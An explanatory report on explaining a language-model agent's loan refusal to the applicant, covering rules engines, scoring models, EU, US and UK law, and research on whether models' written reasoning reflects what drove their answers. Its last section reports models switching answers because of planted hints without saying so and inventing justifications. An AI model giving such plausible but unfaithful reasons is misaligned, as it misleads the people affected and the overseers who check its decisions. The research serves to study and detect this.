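# Explaining a language-model agent's decision to the person it affects

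## How rules-based systems and language-model agents reach a decision about a person

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a system reached its decision in a particular person's case. Banks, employers and public authorities have long used software to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. The person the decision is about, called the affected person here, may ask for the reasons, and in many cases the law entitles them to an answer. How good that answer can be depends on how the system works. A rules-based system applies written conditions to a fixed list of facts, so its reasons are easy to extract. A language-model agent uses a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, to work through a task in several steps. It reads documents, calls other software as tools, and then decides or acts. The affected person is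 seldom the agent's user. In lending, for example, the user is the bank, and the applicant sees only the result.

In an invented case, an applicant with a net income of 2,000 euros a month asks a bank for a loan of 6,000 euros. The applicant pays 900 euros a month, or 45% of income, on existing debts and missed three payments in the past year. Under its written policy, the bank refuses a loan if debt payments exceed 40% of income or if the applicant missed two or more payments.

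### The case in a rules engine

A rules engine stores the policy as conditions and checks each one against the facts on the application. A rule "fires" when its condition is true.

| Rule | Refuse if | This applicant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | debt payments ÷ net income > 40% | 900 ÷ 2,000 = 45% | fires |
| 2 | missed payments in the past year ≥ 2 | 3 | fires |

The list of rules that fired, with the applicant's figures filled in, is the explanation, because the program refused the loan by evaluating exactly these two lines. The list also shows that the applicant's debt payments are 100 euros a month over the 800 that the policy allows on an income of 2,000 euros. Cutting the payments by that amount would still not secure the loan, since the missed payments are enough for a refusal on their own. An engine that stopped at the first rule to fire would reach the same decision but leave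 the second ground out of its trace, so even in a rules-based system a complete explanation depends on a choice by the programmer.

The practice of explaining a decision by printing the rules goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s advisory program that helped physicians identify the organism behind an infection and choose a drug. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes its two best-known commands, WHY and HOW. The physician could type WHY in response to any question from MYCIN. In the paper's sample session, the question was whether a patient caught the infection in hospital, and WHY printed the current goal (finding the category of the organism), the three findings already established, and Rule 037. Under that rule, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, for one family of bacteria. A second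 WHY moved up a level, to the rule that uses the category. HOW worked in the other direction. Given a finding, it printed the rules that established it or, if the finding came from the physician, the words "You said so" and the number of the question.

Both commands used the history tree, a record that MYCIN built during the consultation. Each node held a goal, the rules the program had tried for that goal, whether each rule succeeded, and why any failed. The program could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. If asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it looked up the rules that would have concluded streptococcus and reported what had stopped them. The loan engine can do the same on a smaller scale. If the applicant asks why the bank wants to know about missed payments, the engine can cite Rule 2. If they ask how the bank arrived at 45%, it can show the calculation, 900 divided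 by 2,000, with both figures taken from the application form.

The trace stops there and leaves out two things. The first is a judgement someone made before the engine ran, about which of the applicant's outgoings counted as debt. The second is the reasoning behind the rules. William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that they lacked what a student most needs. One rule bars the program from prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule omits both the mechanism (the drug settles in developing bones) and the consequence people care about (blackened permanent teeth). In MYCIN, WHY meant only "In what rule does this goal appear", together with what that rule concludes. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they followed themselves, the physicians very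 often could not.

The bank's trace has the same limit. It shows that 45 is above the threshold of 40, but not why the bank chose 40, or why two missed payments disqualify an applicant when one does not. The reasons for these policies, if anyone wrote them down, are in a credit committee paper or a study of past defaults. An applicant who thinks the threshold is unfair can learn from the trace only which threshold to challenge.

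### Scoring models

Statistical scoring models fall between the rules engine and the agent. Like the engine, such a model takes a fixed set of inputs, but it returns a number, such as an estimated probability of default, which the bank compares with a cut-off. The model derives its weights from past loans instead of following conditions that someone wrote. In more complex models, the effect of one input also depends on the values of the others, so the bank has no rule to cite. A simple linear scorecard is a partial exception because anyone can read its weights.

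*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type as a fixed function, y = f(x), where x is the list of inputs and y is the output. Because the list is fixed, attribution methods can score how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, compares the output with and without a given input across combinations of the other inputs and averages the differences. For the loan applicant, it might attribute most of the refusal to the missed payments and a smaller part to the debts.

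Chaduvula and colleagues tested how stable such scores are, using models that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they slightly altered the data, the ranking of influential words changed little for a simple linear model (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order) and more for a small neural network (0.61). Stable scores can still be wrong, but the applicant's question at least has a definite form, because the set of inputs is fixed and known, and each input either had some effect or had none.

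### The same application before an agent

Lenders have started using agents, but mostly not to make the final decision. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of such systems on mortgage paperwork, reports that lenders have recently begun to use them alongside human loan officers. Deutsche Bank's technology chief said in Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* that AI has cut some decisions on loans to smaller companies from weeks to minutes. These are corporate loans, however, and the article does not establish how much a human still decides. Older surveys suggest that use was limited. Newsbeast's *Τράπεζες και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news article on an analysis by the consultancy EY, reports that 16% of banks had fully deployed agents by EY's 2025 count, and that 2% of AI uses in British finance involved fully autonomous decisions in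 2024. It is therefore still unusual for an agent to refuse a consumer loan by itself, but that case shows the problem of explanation most clearly.

A bank can also use a language model without an agent. In the simplest design in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026), a study of insurance decisions, the model receives the application and a fixed guidebook and returns a decision in a single call. It does not search for further documents, check for missing items or query outside sources. An agent adds steps of this kind. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes planning as the distinctive feature of an agent, because the language model itself breaks the task into subtasks and picks the tools for them.

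Suppose the bank gives its agent the same two limits and also tells it to take account of "mitigating circumstances". A run is one complete execution of the agent on one case, from the first input to the decision. In this example, the run has five steps.

1. It reads the applicant's bank statements and works out an income of 2,000 euros and debt payments of 900 euros a month.
2. It reads a letter in which the applicant describes a hospital stay and connects it with the missed payments.
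3. It queries a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, and receives the figure of three missed payments.
4. It weighs the debts, the missed payments and the letter against one another as a question of mitigating circumstances.
5. It refuses the loan.

The agent reaches the same outcome as the rules engine, but it could have done so in several ways. It may have accepted the letter, set the missed payments aside and refused on the debts alone. It may have dismissed the letter because the dates did not fit. Or it may have given the letter no weight. An applicant in the first case should reduce their debts, while one in the second might do better to send the hospital's discharge papers. The refusal alone does not show which of these happened, and each of the five steps makes it harder to find out in a different way.

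The instruction to a language-model agent sets no closed list of factors. The loan task in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by agents, is typical. The model must decide whether to approve an application and assign an interest tier from 1 to 5, but the instruction names no factors. One variant adds that the model should first reason about "the relevant qualifications, risks, and fit", so the model decides what is relevant. Another allows the model to request one more piece of information before it decides, so the evidence can also differ between applicants.

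Details that no policy mentions can affect a language-model agent's decision. Toles and colleagues inserted deposits into bank statements, varied only the payer's name, and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models picked out 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. The experiment did not test loan decisions, but a bank that looked for its reasons only among the factors in its own policy would miss any effect of the payer's name.

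The two systems also get their evidence differently. The rules engine received the figure of 900 euros as an input, whereas the agent had to derive it from lines of text that follow no standard format. Toles and colleagues built 188 test cases around 47 questions of the kind that loan officers ask. The best unmodified model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 80.8% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included items. They then examined all 36 wrong answers it gave when asked to list transactions. In a third of them, it had misread what a transaction was, for example by treating a personal loan as a buy-now-pay-later purchase. Newer models may do better, but mistakes of this type can change the decision when an applicant is near a threshold. If 100 of the applicant's 900 euros were really a monthly transfer to a sister, which the agent took for a loan repayment, the true ratio would be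 exactly 40% and the debt limit would not apply.

Unlike a limit of 40%, the phrase "mitigating circumstances" in the agent's instruction needs interpretation even when the facts are settled. It doesn't specify whether the hospital stay must fall in the same months as the missed payments, or whether illness can excuse a high debt ratio as well as a poor payment record. The agent has to decide these points anew in each run, usually without indicating that it has done so. Human loan officers also interpret vague terms, and banks have trained and supervised them for that reason.

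Language models can also misapply terms that are not vague. In one error that Toles and colleagues reviewed, the model classified a one-time housing payment as recurring on the grounds that it might recur. Errors also tended to repeat. When Gemini answered a question wrongly for one set of documents, it was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong for a second set as when it had answered correctly for the first. Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from settled false beliefs and few from chance. A bank's agent may therefore apply, with some consistency, something close to a rule that nobody at the bank has read.

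Because each step depends on earlier ones, an early error can determine the outcome. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that queries a database with a badly composed request, receives incomplete data, treats them as complete and draws false conclusions. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe a longer example in which an error of perception constrains the agent's reasoning two steps later, then its choice of tool, and becomes apparent as a failure only seven steps after the error. An explanation of the last step alone would not reveal the original error.

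In the loan case, an agent that has already settled on 45% may treat the letter as an excuse from someone who borrows too much. If it had read the letter first, it might have interpreted the statements more charitably.

In a different field, airline customer service, Chaduvula and colleagues examined an agent's runs on fifty tasks and had a second language model mark the faults in each run. The agent lost track of the state of the case, for example by acting on outdated or confused facts, in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. These results are consistent with errors building up unnoticed, but they show only an association, the sample is small, and the judge was itself a language model.

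Running the same file again might also produce a different path and result, although the AEPD attributes this to poor control over particular systems and denies that it is inherent in agents. The parts of the system seldom belong to one company. The bank may rent the language model from one supplier and the document reader from another, and the credit bureau is a third company with its own records. According to the AEPD, such services change independently and under different contracts. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) adds that one vendor's platform may combine a scoring model, a text generator and an agent, and warns of "a rating no one can reconstruct".

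*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage application that four agents handle in turn. The first agent puts the applicant's debts at 32% of income, and the second, after verification, puts them at 35.3%. Each agent logs its work in its own database, so an investigator has to match the entries by hand to discover that the figure changed.

Explaining each component separately does not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues argue that the results of the available techniques cannot be added up on a common scale, because one technique highlights regions of an image, another highlights the words a model attended to, and a third lists the actions it took. Applying SHAP to whole steps instead of inputs does not work either, because SHAP has to compare the system with and without each part, and an agent without the step that reads the bank statements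 has nothing to pass to the later steps. For these reasons, Chaduvula and colleagues treat the entire run as the thing to explain.

### Faithful, plausible, built-in and post-hoc explanations

The bank might now tell the applicant that the debt burden is too high and that the hospital stay does not account for all three missed payments. Most readers would find this explanation convincing, which makes it plausible, whether or not it is true of the run. A faithful explanation names what produced the decision. If the credit bureau's reply had already settled the matter and the letter played no part, the bank's second reason is plausible but unfaithful.

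A faithful explanation can also sound strange. "The system counted a transfer to your sister as a loan repayment" would be an odd reason for a bank to give, but if that is how the ratio came to exceed 40%, it is the faithful explanation and the one most useful to the applicant. A faithful explanation describes what happened in the run, so if the decision was bad, it will include the mistake.

The rules that a rules engine prints are the ones the program executed, so a convincing explanation from it is usually also accurate. Language models routinely produce convincing text, including written reasoning, the text that a model generates before its answer. Zhu and colleagues and Chaduvula and colleagues both caution that such text can differ from the real causes of the output. Experts may also miss the difference. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which specialists relied on how well an explanation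 matched their prior knowledge, which is a concern for a bank whose credit officers are supposed to check the agent's reasons.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A built-in explanation gives reasons that the system produces as part of its decision steps, as the rules engine does when it records which rules fired. A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody works out afterwards by testing or analysing the system. Attribution scores are post-hoc, and so is the reply an agent gives when a bank employee asks it a week later why it refused the loan. The model generates that reply from whatever record it receives, and nothing ties the new text to the computation that led to the refusal. Written reasoning is harder to classify. The agent produces it during the run, so it looks built-in, but evidence is needed to establish whether the decision depended on it.

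All of these terms apply to a single decision rather than to the system in general. MYCIN handled questions about the two separately. A physician who asked how the program decides that an organism might be streptococcus received the relevant rules. To ask about the case at hand, the physician had to name the particular organism, and the program then consulted the history tree. A bank that tells an applicant "our system considers income, debts, payment history and personal circumstances" has answered only the general question, because the statement is equally true of every applicant the bank accepted.

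Even sound statistics over many runs have the same shortcoming. Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each of their airline runs to six yes-or-no marks for different faults, fitted a simple model that predicted success from the marks, and applied SHAP to it. This produced a sensible ranking of which faults mattered most overall, but it could not show what had gone wrong in any particular run. Similarly, a bank might establish that missed payments strongly affect its decisions across thousands of applications, and still not know whether they had any effect on its decision about one applicant who had sent a letter from hospital.

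## What the law says the person must be told

The refused applicant's right to an explanation comes from several laws, which differ in who must explain and what triggers the duty. European data protection law mainly covers decisions that software makes alone. EU consumer credit law and the AI Act also cover decisions in which a human takes part. American law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, however it made the decision.

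### When the GDPR applies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the loan case that is the bank, even if it rents the language model from a supplier. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

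An agent that refuses a loan by itself clearly falls within the article. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. More often, software produces an assessment and someone else acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the figure to lenders. When a woman asked it for information about her data, SCHUFA maintained that its business partners made the actual decisions.

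The court disagreed and held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given one, because lenders generally do not have the information behind the score.

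The same reasoning could apply to a loan officer who signs the agent's refusals. If the officer almost always agrees with the agent, its output is as decisive as SCHUFA's score was. But the judgment does not settle this case, because the court was considering an arrangement between separate companies, and here the bank both runs the agent and employs the officer. Non-binding guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities also support extending the reasoning to the officer, since they count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome.

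Unlike SCHUFA, the credit bureau in the loan case reports a fact about the past, that the applicant missed three payments, and not an assessment of the person. If it sent a score instead, and the agent refused nearly everyone with a low score, the bureau would have to explain the score to the applicant.

The hospital letter raises a separate problem because it contains health data. Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may not rest on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The bank invites its agent to use health data by telling it to consider mitigating circumstances, but an applicant who merely encloses a letter has probably not explicitly consented to that use. A faithful explanation that mentions the letter could therefore expose an infringement, which gives the bank a motive to leave the letter out.

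### What the explanation must contain

When Article 22 applies, the applicant can ask the bank under Article 15(1)(h) for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The bank normally has one month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same kind of information without being asked. Under Article 12(1), the information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

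For years, scholars disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a decision made about them. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) trace the dispute to the regulation's drafting, which mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71. Recitals are part of the preamble and help to interpret the articles, but create no rights of their own. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU resolved the main question by finding "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h).

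The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court held that this did not explain the result. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing further.

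The Vienna court that heard the customer's appeal asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check all this.

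The CJEU required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result, but it did not adopt the list. For a language-model agent, "actually" matters most, because the bank's written policy describes the procedure the bank intended. If the agent decided during the run that a hospital stay could excuse missed payments but not a high debt ratio, it actually applied a principle that is not in the policy.

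A controller does not meet the requirement by simply handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A bank therefore cannot satisfy the applicant's request by sending the complete log of the agent's run, although it may need that log to work out what to say. The bank also cannot excuse itself by saying that the system is too complicated, because the court held that complexity does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain.

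The explanation must also allow the person to understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is not in the corresponding passage of the provisional English judgment. The release is an unofficial document for the media, but the addition fits the judgment's emphasis on procedure. Telling the loan applicant that the bank used "your bank statements" would help little unless they were also told that it counted 900 euros of outgoings as debt payments.

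For profiling like that in the Austrian case, the court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, meaning a statement of how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. It left the decision to the Vienna court, which it said "could" find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible, so the ruling does not establish that counterfactuals are always enough. The bank can read such a statement directly from the rules engine's two limits, but for the agent the statement is a prediction about how the system would behave, and the bank would have to test it.

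The favourable information the agency had given the customer contradicted the refusal. The court also held that if the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described, she was entitled to see the real one and the agency had to explain the difference. She could check the accuracy of her own data under the general right of access at the start of Article 15(1). By the same logic, the loan applicant should be able to see the figures the agent itself produced. Its total of 900 euros is information about the applicant, and so is its classification of a transfer to a sister as a loan repayment.

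### Trade secrets and outside suppliers

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. A controller that believes the requested information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

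The bank might regard its 40% limit, or the instructions it wrote for the agent, as a secret. It may ask for protection, but it no longer makes the final decision. The judgment does not specify whether the bank must approach the authority unprompted or only after the applicant has complained. If a complaint is required, an applicant who accepts a vague letter without complaining will never benefit from the procedure.

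The outside suppliers described in the AEPD's non-binding guidance on agents may also hold much of the information a bank would need for its explanation. The Austrian ruling makes no exception for a controller that never obtained the information. A bank should therefore secure the supplier's cooperation in the contract, so that it can answer when an applicant asks.

### EU consumer credit law

The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, will apply from 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, so a loan of 6,000 euros would normally fall within it. Article 18(8) places the duty on the lender. The duty applies more broadly than under the GDPR because the creditworthiness assessment need only involve automated processing of personal data, so the lender still has the duty even if a loan officer considers the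 decision carefully before signing it.

If the applicant asks, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The applicant may also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell the applicant without delay and, where relevant, say that it used automated processing and that the applicant can have a human assess the case.

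The directive also bars lenders from using health data and other special categories of personal data in the assessment. From November, a bank that asks its agent to consider a hospital letter may be breaking this rule, however well it explains the decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. Under Article 86, when an organisation using such a system (the "deployer") bases a decision on its output, the person affected can request an explanation. The deployer must then clearly explain the role the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

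Article 86 therefore covers a refusal by a loan officer who first genuinely considers the agent's recommendation. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For a fully automated refusal, the applicant would rely on the GDPR, and for many loans Article 86 will add little to the new directive. Article 86 may matter more to a rejected job applicant, who has no comparable directive to rely on.

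It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The official text on EUR-Lex amends nothing between Article 77 and Article 95, so the wording of Article 86 is unchanged. The new timetable, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms did not move.

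An applicant who invokes the article today could still meet two objections. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027, because the provision that makes them so, Article 6(2), is in the postponed part of the Act. The bank could also point to the amended Article 111(2), under which the Act covers high-risk systems already in service on the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that put its agent into service in 2026 might then remain outside Article 86 until it significantly redesigned the agent. Systems intended for public authorities, such as one that decides on benefits, have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

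The Omnibus on AI did not change GDPR Article 22. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the law's full title, which lists the three regulations it amends, and the GDPR is not one of them. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission published a second omnibus at the same time, on data and cybersecurity rules. That proposal would reword Article 22, but unless it becomes law, the article stands as the court quoted it in 2025.

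### The United States and the United Kingdom

American law ties the duty to explain to the refusal, whatever technology produced it. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

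The official commentary on the regulation explicitly requires the stated reasons to be true. Under comment 9(b)(2)-4, a lender that uses a credit scoring system may give as reasons only factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the real reason even if the applicant cannot see what that factor has to do with creditworthiness. The bank that mistook a transfer to a sister for a loan repayment could therefore hardly give a more respectable-sounding reason instead. The American duty is otherwise lighter than the European one. According to the commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

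The rules don't fit an agent well. Regulation B reserves the term "credit scoring system" for statistically validated systems and classifies every other method as "judgmental". An agent that weighs a letter against a debt ratio would probably be judgmental. For such methods, the commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", and in the loan case there is no such person. The drafters plainly had a human in mind, but the sensible reading is that the bank must report the factors the agent actually considered.

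In a May 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, took the view that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The circular is not binding, and lenders should not rely on it alone, since the CFPB withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, so it would remain if the circular were withdrawn.

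In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the country's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules generally permit solely automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the EU prohibits them with exceptions. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The controller must then give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses health data, as it would if the agent relied on the hospital letter. The right of access under Article 15 remains, but because the Austrian ruling came after Brexit, British courts may take it into account without having to follow it.

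The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation, including the reasons for the decision, the data used and who is responsible. It is not a statutory code. It predates the 2025 Act and language-model agents, and the ICO put it under review after the Act passed.

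### What legal experts expected

None of these texts prescribes a technique. State and colleagues therefore showed lawyers the output of several common techniques and asked whether it would satisfy the GDPR. They approached about thirty specialists, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six people for about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, participants acted as the in-house legal adviser of a bank whose statistical model refused credit to customers it rated as high-risk. Each participant saw one correct and one mistaken refusal, with three types of explanation for each.

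All the participants saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall. They found it hard to understand and wanted it to refer to the customer's own case. Some thought SHAP scores for the individual decision would at least show a customer where to inquire further, but most considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

Counterfactual examples described customers with slightly different data whom the model would have accepted. A small majority of the answers rated these examples suitable for contesting a decision, but the participants considered them inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness. One participant thought such an explanation "great to make a customer happy" because it showed how to improve a later application, but could not see how it would help anyone assess discrimination. The court's suggestion about varying the data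 needs some caution, because a customer can learn from a counterfactual what to change without learning whether the bank was entitled to refuse.

A fourth technique expressed the decision as a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome. Only four people assessed it, and their opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the alternatives. Participants repeatedly asked for plain text alongside the charts. In two interviews they also asked for a justification, an account of why the decision was legally acceptable as well as how the model had reached it. Whether the refusal was correct or mistaken made no noticeable difference to participants' answers.

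The sample is far too small to establish what lawyers in general think, as State and colleagues acknowledge. The model also had a fixed list of inputs, so the participants never had to judge an explanation of an agent's run. The scenario assumed that every explanation described the model accurately, so the study can show that the lawyers found even accurate explanations hard to use, but not whether they would notice a false one.

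### Four tests for the bank's answer

For the bank, the duties come down to four tests. To apply them, suppose the agent accepted the hospital letter, disregarded the missed payments and refused the loan only because of the debts.

| Test | Main legal basis | An answer that fails | An answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the person | GDPR Article 15(1)(h); Regulation B | "We consider income, debts, payment history and personal circumstances." | "Your debt payments are 900 euros a month, or 45% of your income. Our limit is 40%." |
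| True to the decision | "Actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; comment 9(b)(2)-4 | "We refused because you missed three payments." | "We accepted your letter and did not count the missed payments against you." |
| Intelligible | GDPR Article 12(1); Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | The complete log of the agent's run | A few plain sentences with the applicant's own figures |
| Usable to challenge | GDPR Article 22(3); Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | "You did not meet our lending criteria." | A list of the payments counted as debt, and how to request a human review |

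The answer about the missed payments shows why the bank has to apply the tests separately. It is specific and easy to understand, and the applicant did miss three payments, but it is unfaithful. The list of payments would be far more useful because it would reveal the mistake about the transfer to the sister.

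## Using the agent's written reasoning as the explanation

The bank's cheapest way to answer the applicant is to pass on the reasoning the agent wrote before it refused the loan, since many language models produce such reasoning by default. It might read: "Debt payments of 900 euros are 45% of net income, above the 40% limit. The hospital stay explains two of the three missed payments. On balance, refuse."

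The agent's written reasoning is specific to the applicant and easy to understand, and a loan officer could check its figures against the bank statements. It is harder to check whether the reasoning reflects how the agent made the decision. It might leave out something that influenced the agent, or give reasons that made no difference. Researchers have tested for both faults, mostly with exam questions but also with job and loan applications.

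### How the text can shape the answer and still be incomplete

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of one. It produces each token by processing all the text before it, including the instructions, the documents and what it has already generated. When the loan agent generates "refuse", its input includes its own sentence about the 45%. Written reasoning can therefore affect the decision, and it often improves results on difficult problems because later steps can use the intermediate results.

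The applicant's name, the payers' names on the bank statements and the style of the letter are also part of the input. They can make "refuse" more or less likely without being mentioned in the written reasoning, because nothing forces the model to list every influence. They can also affect the reasoning itself. For example, a clumsily written letter might lead the model to write that the hospital stay explains only two of the missed payments, when it would have excused all three if the letter had been better written. That sentence would then contribute to the refusal without revealing that the letter's style had influenced the model.

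### Tests with planted hints

In the most common test, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the suggested option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account would have to mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, justified their new answers without mentioning the hint.

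In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked a model which culture of temple-mound builders lived mainly on maize and squash, and it correctly chose the Mississippian. When the question also mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured the Hohokam, the model switched to that answer. In one response it wrote that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it simply made the false claim that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds, which supported the new answer.

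Chua and Evans tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, acknowledge such influences more often than earlier models. When the professor's suggestion changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. But when a small black square marked the suggested option, R1 acknowledged it in only 25% of cases. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", the models acknowledged the effect only occasionally, if at all.

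Training may be part of the cause. Developers often reward earlier models for responses that look good as a whole, including the reasoning. Whoever scores a response doesn't know that a hint changed the answer, so acknowledging the hint can look like a mistake. Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' scoring systems, so they used GPT-4o to score pairs of responses, and it gave higher scores to the ones that didn't mention the hint. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that training models to write convincing text can make the text less faithful.

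Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported lower figures for reasoning models, using six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six types on twelve open-weight models. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used was a poor guide to how often it acknowledged the hint.

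These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Chen measured 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young measured 74.8% and suggests the difference came from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even on identical responses, the average across the twelve models was 69.7% with one automatic judge and 82.6% with another. A bank could not use any of these figures as a measure of how reliable its own agent's reasoning is.

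The differences between hints are more useful. When a hint swayed the models Young tested, they acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases if it was an answer key obtained without authorisation, but in only 35.5% if it was an answer they had supposedly given earlier. A loan file can easily contain something similar to that earlier answer, such as a note that the bank refused the same applicant last year. The results on exam questions give the bank a reason to doubt that an agent's reasoning would mention such a note, though they cannot establish how often an agent would follow one.

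### Contradictory answers without a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same problem in ordinary questions, because planted hints are artificial. It uses 4,834 pairs in which the second question reverses the first, so that one correct answer is yes and the other is no. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. The model correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, but wrongly answered no to the second in 126 of 200.

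Its reasons changed with the question. It compared the hemispheres for the first question, but in one response to the second it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In other pairs, models gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported the answer.

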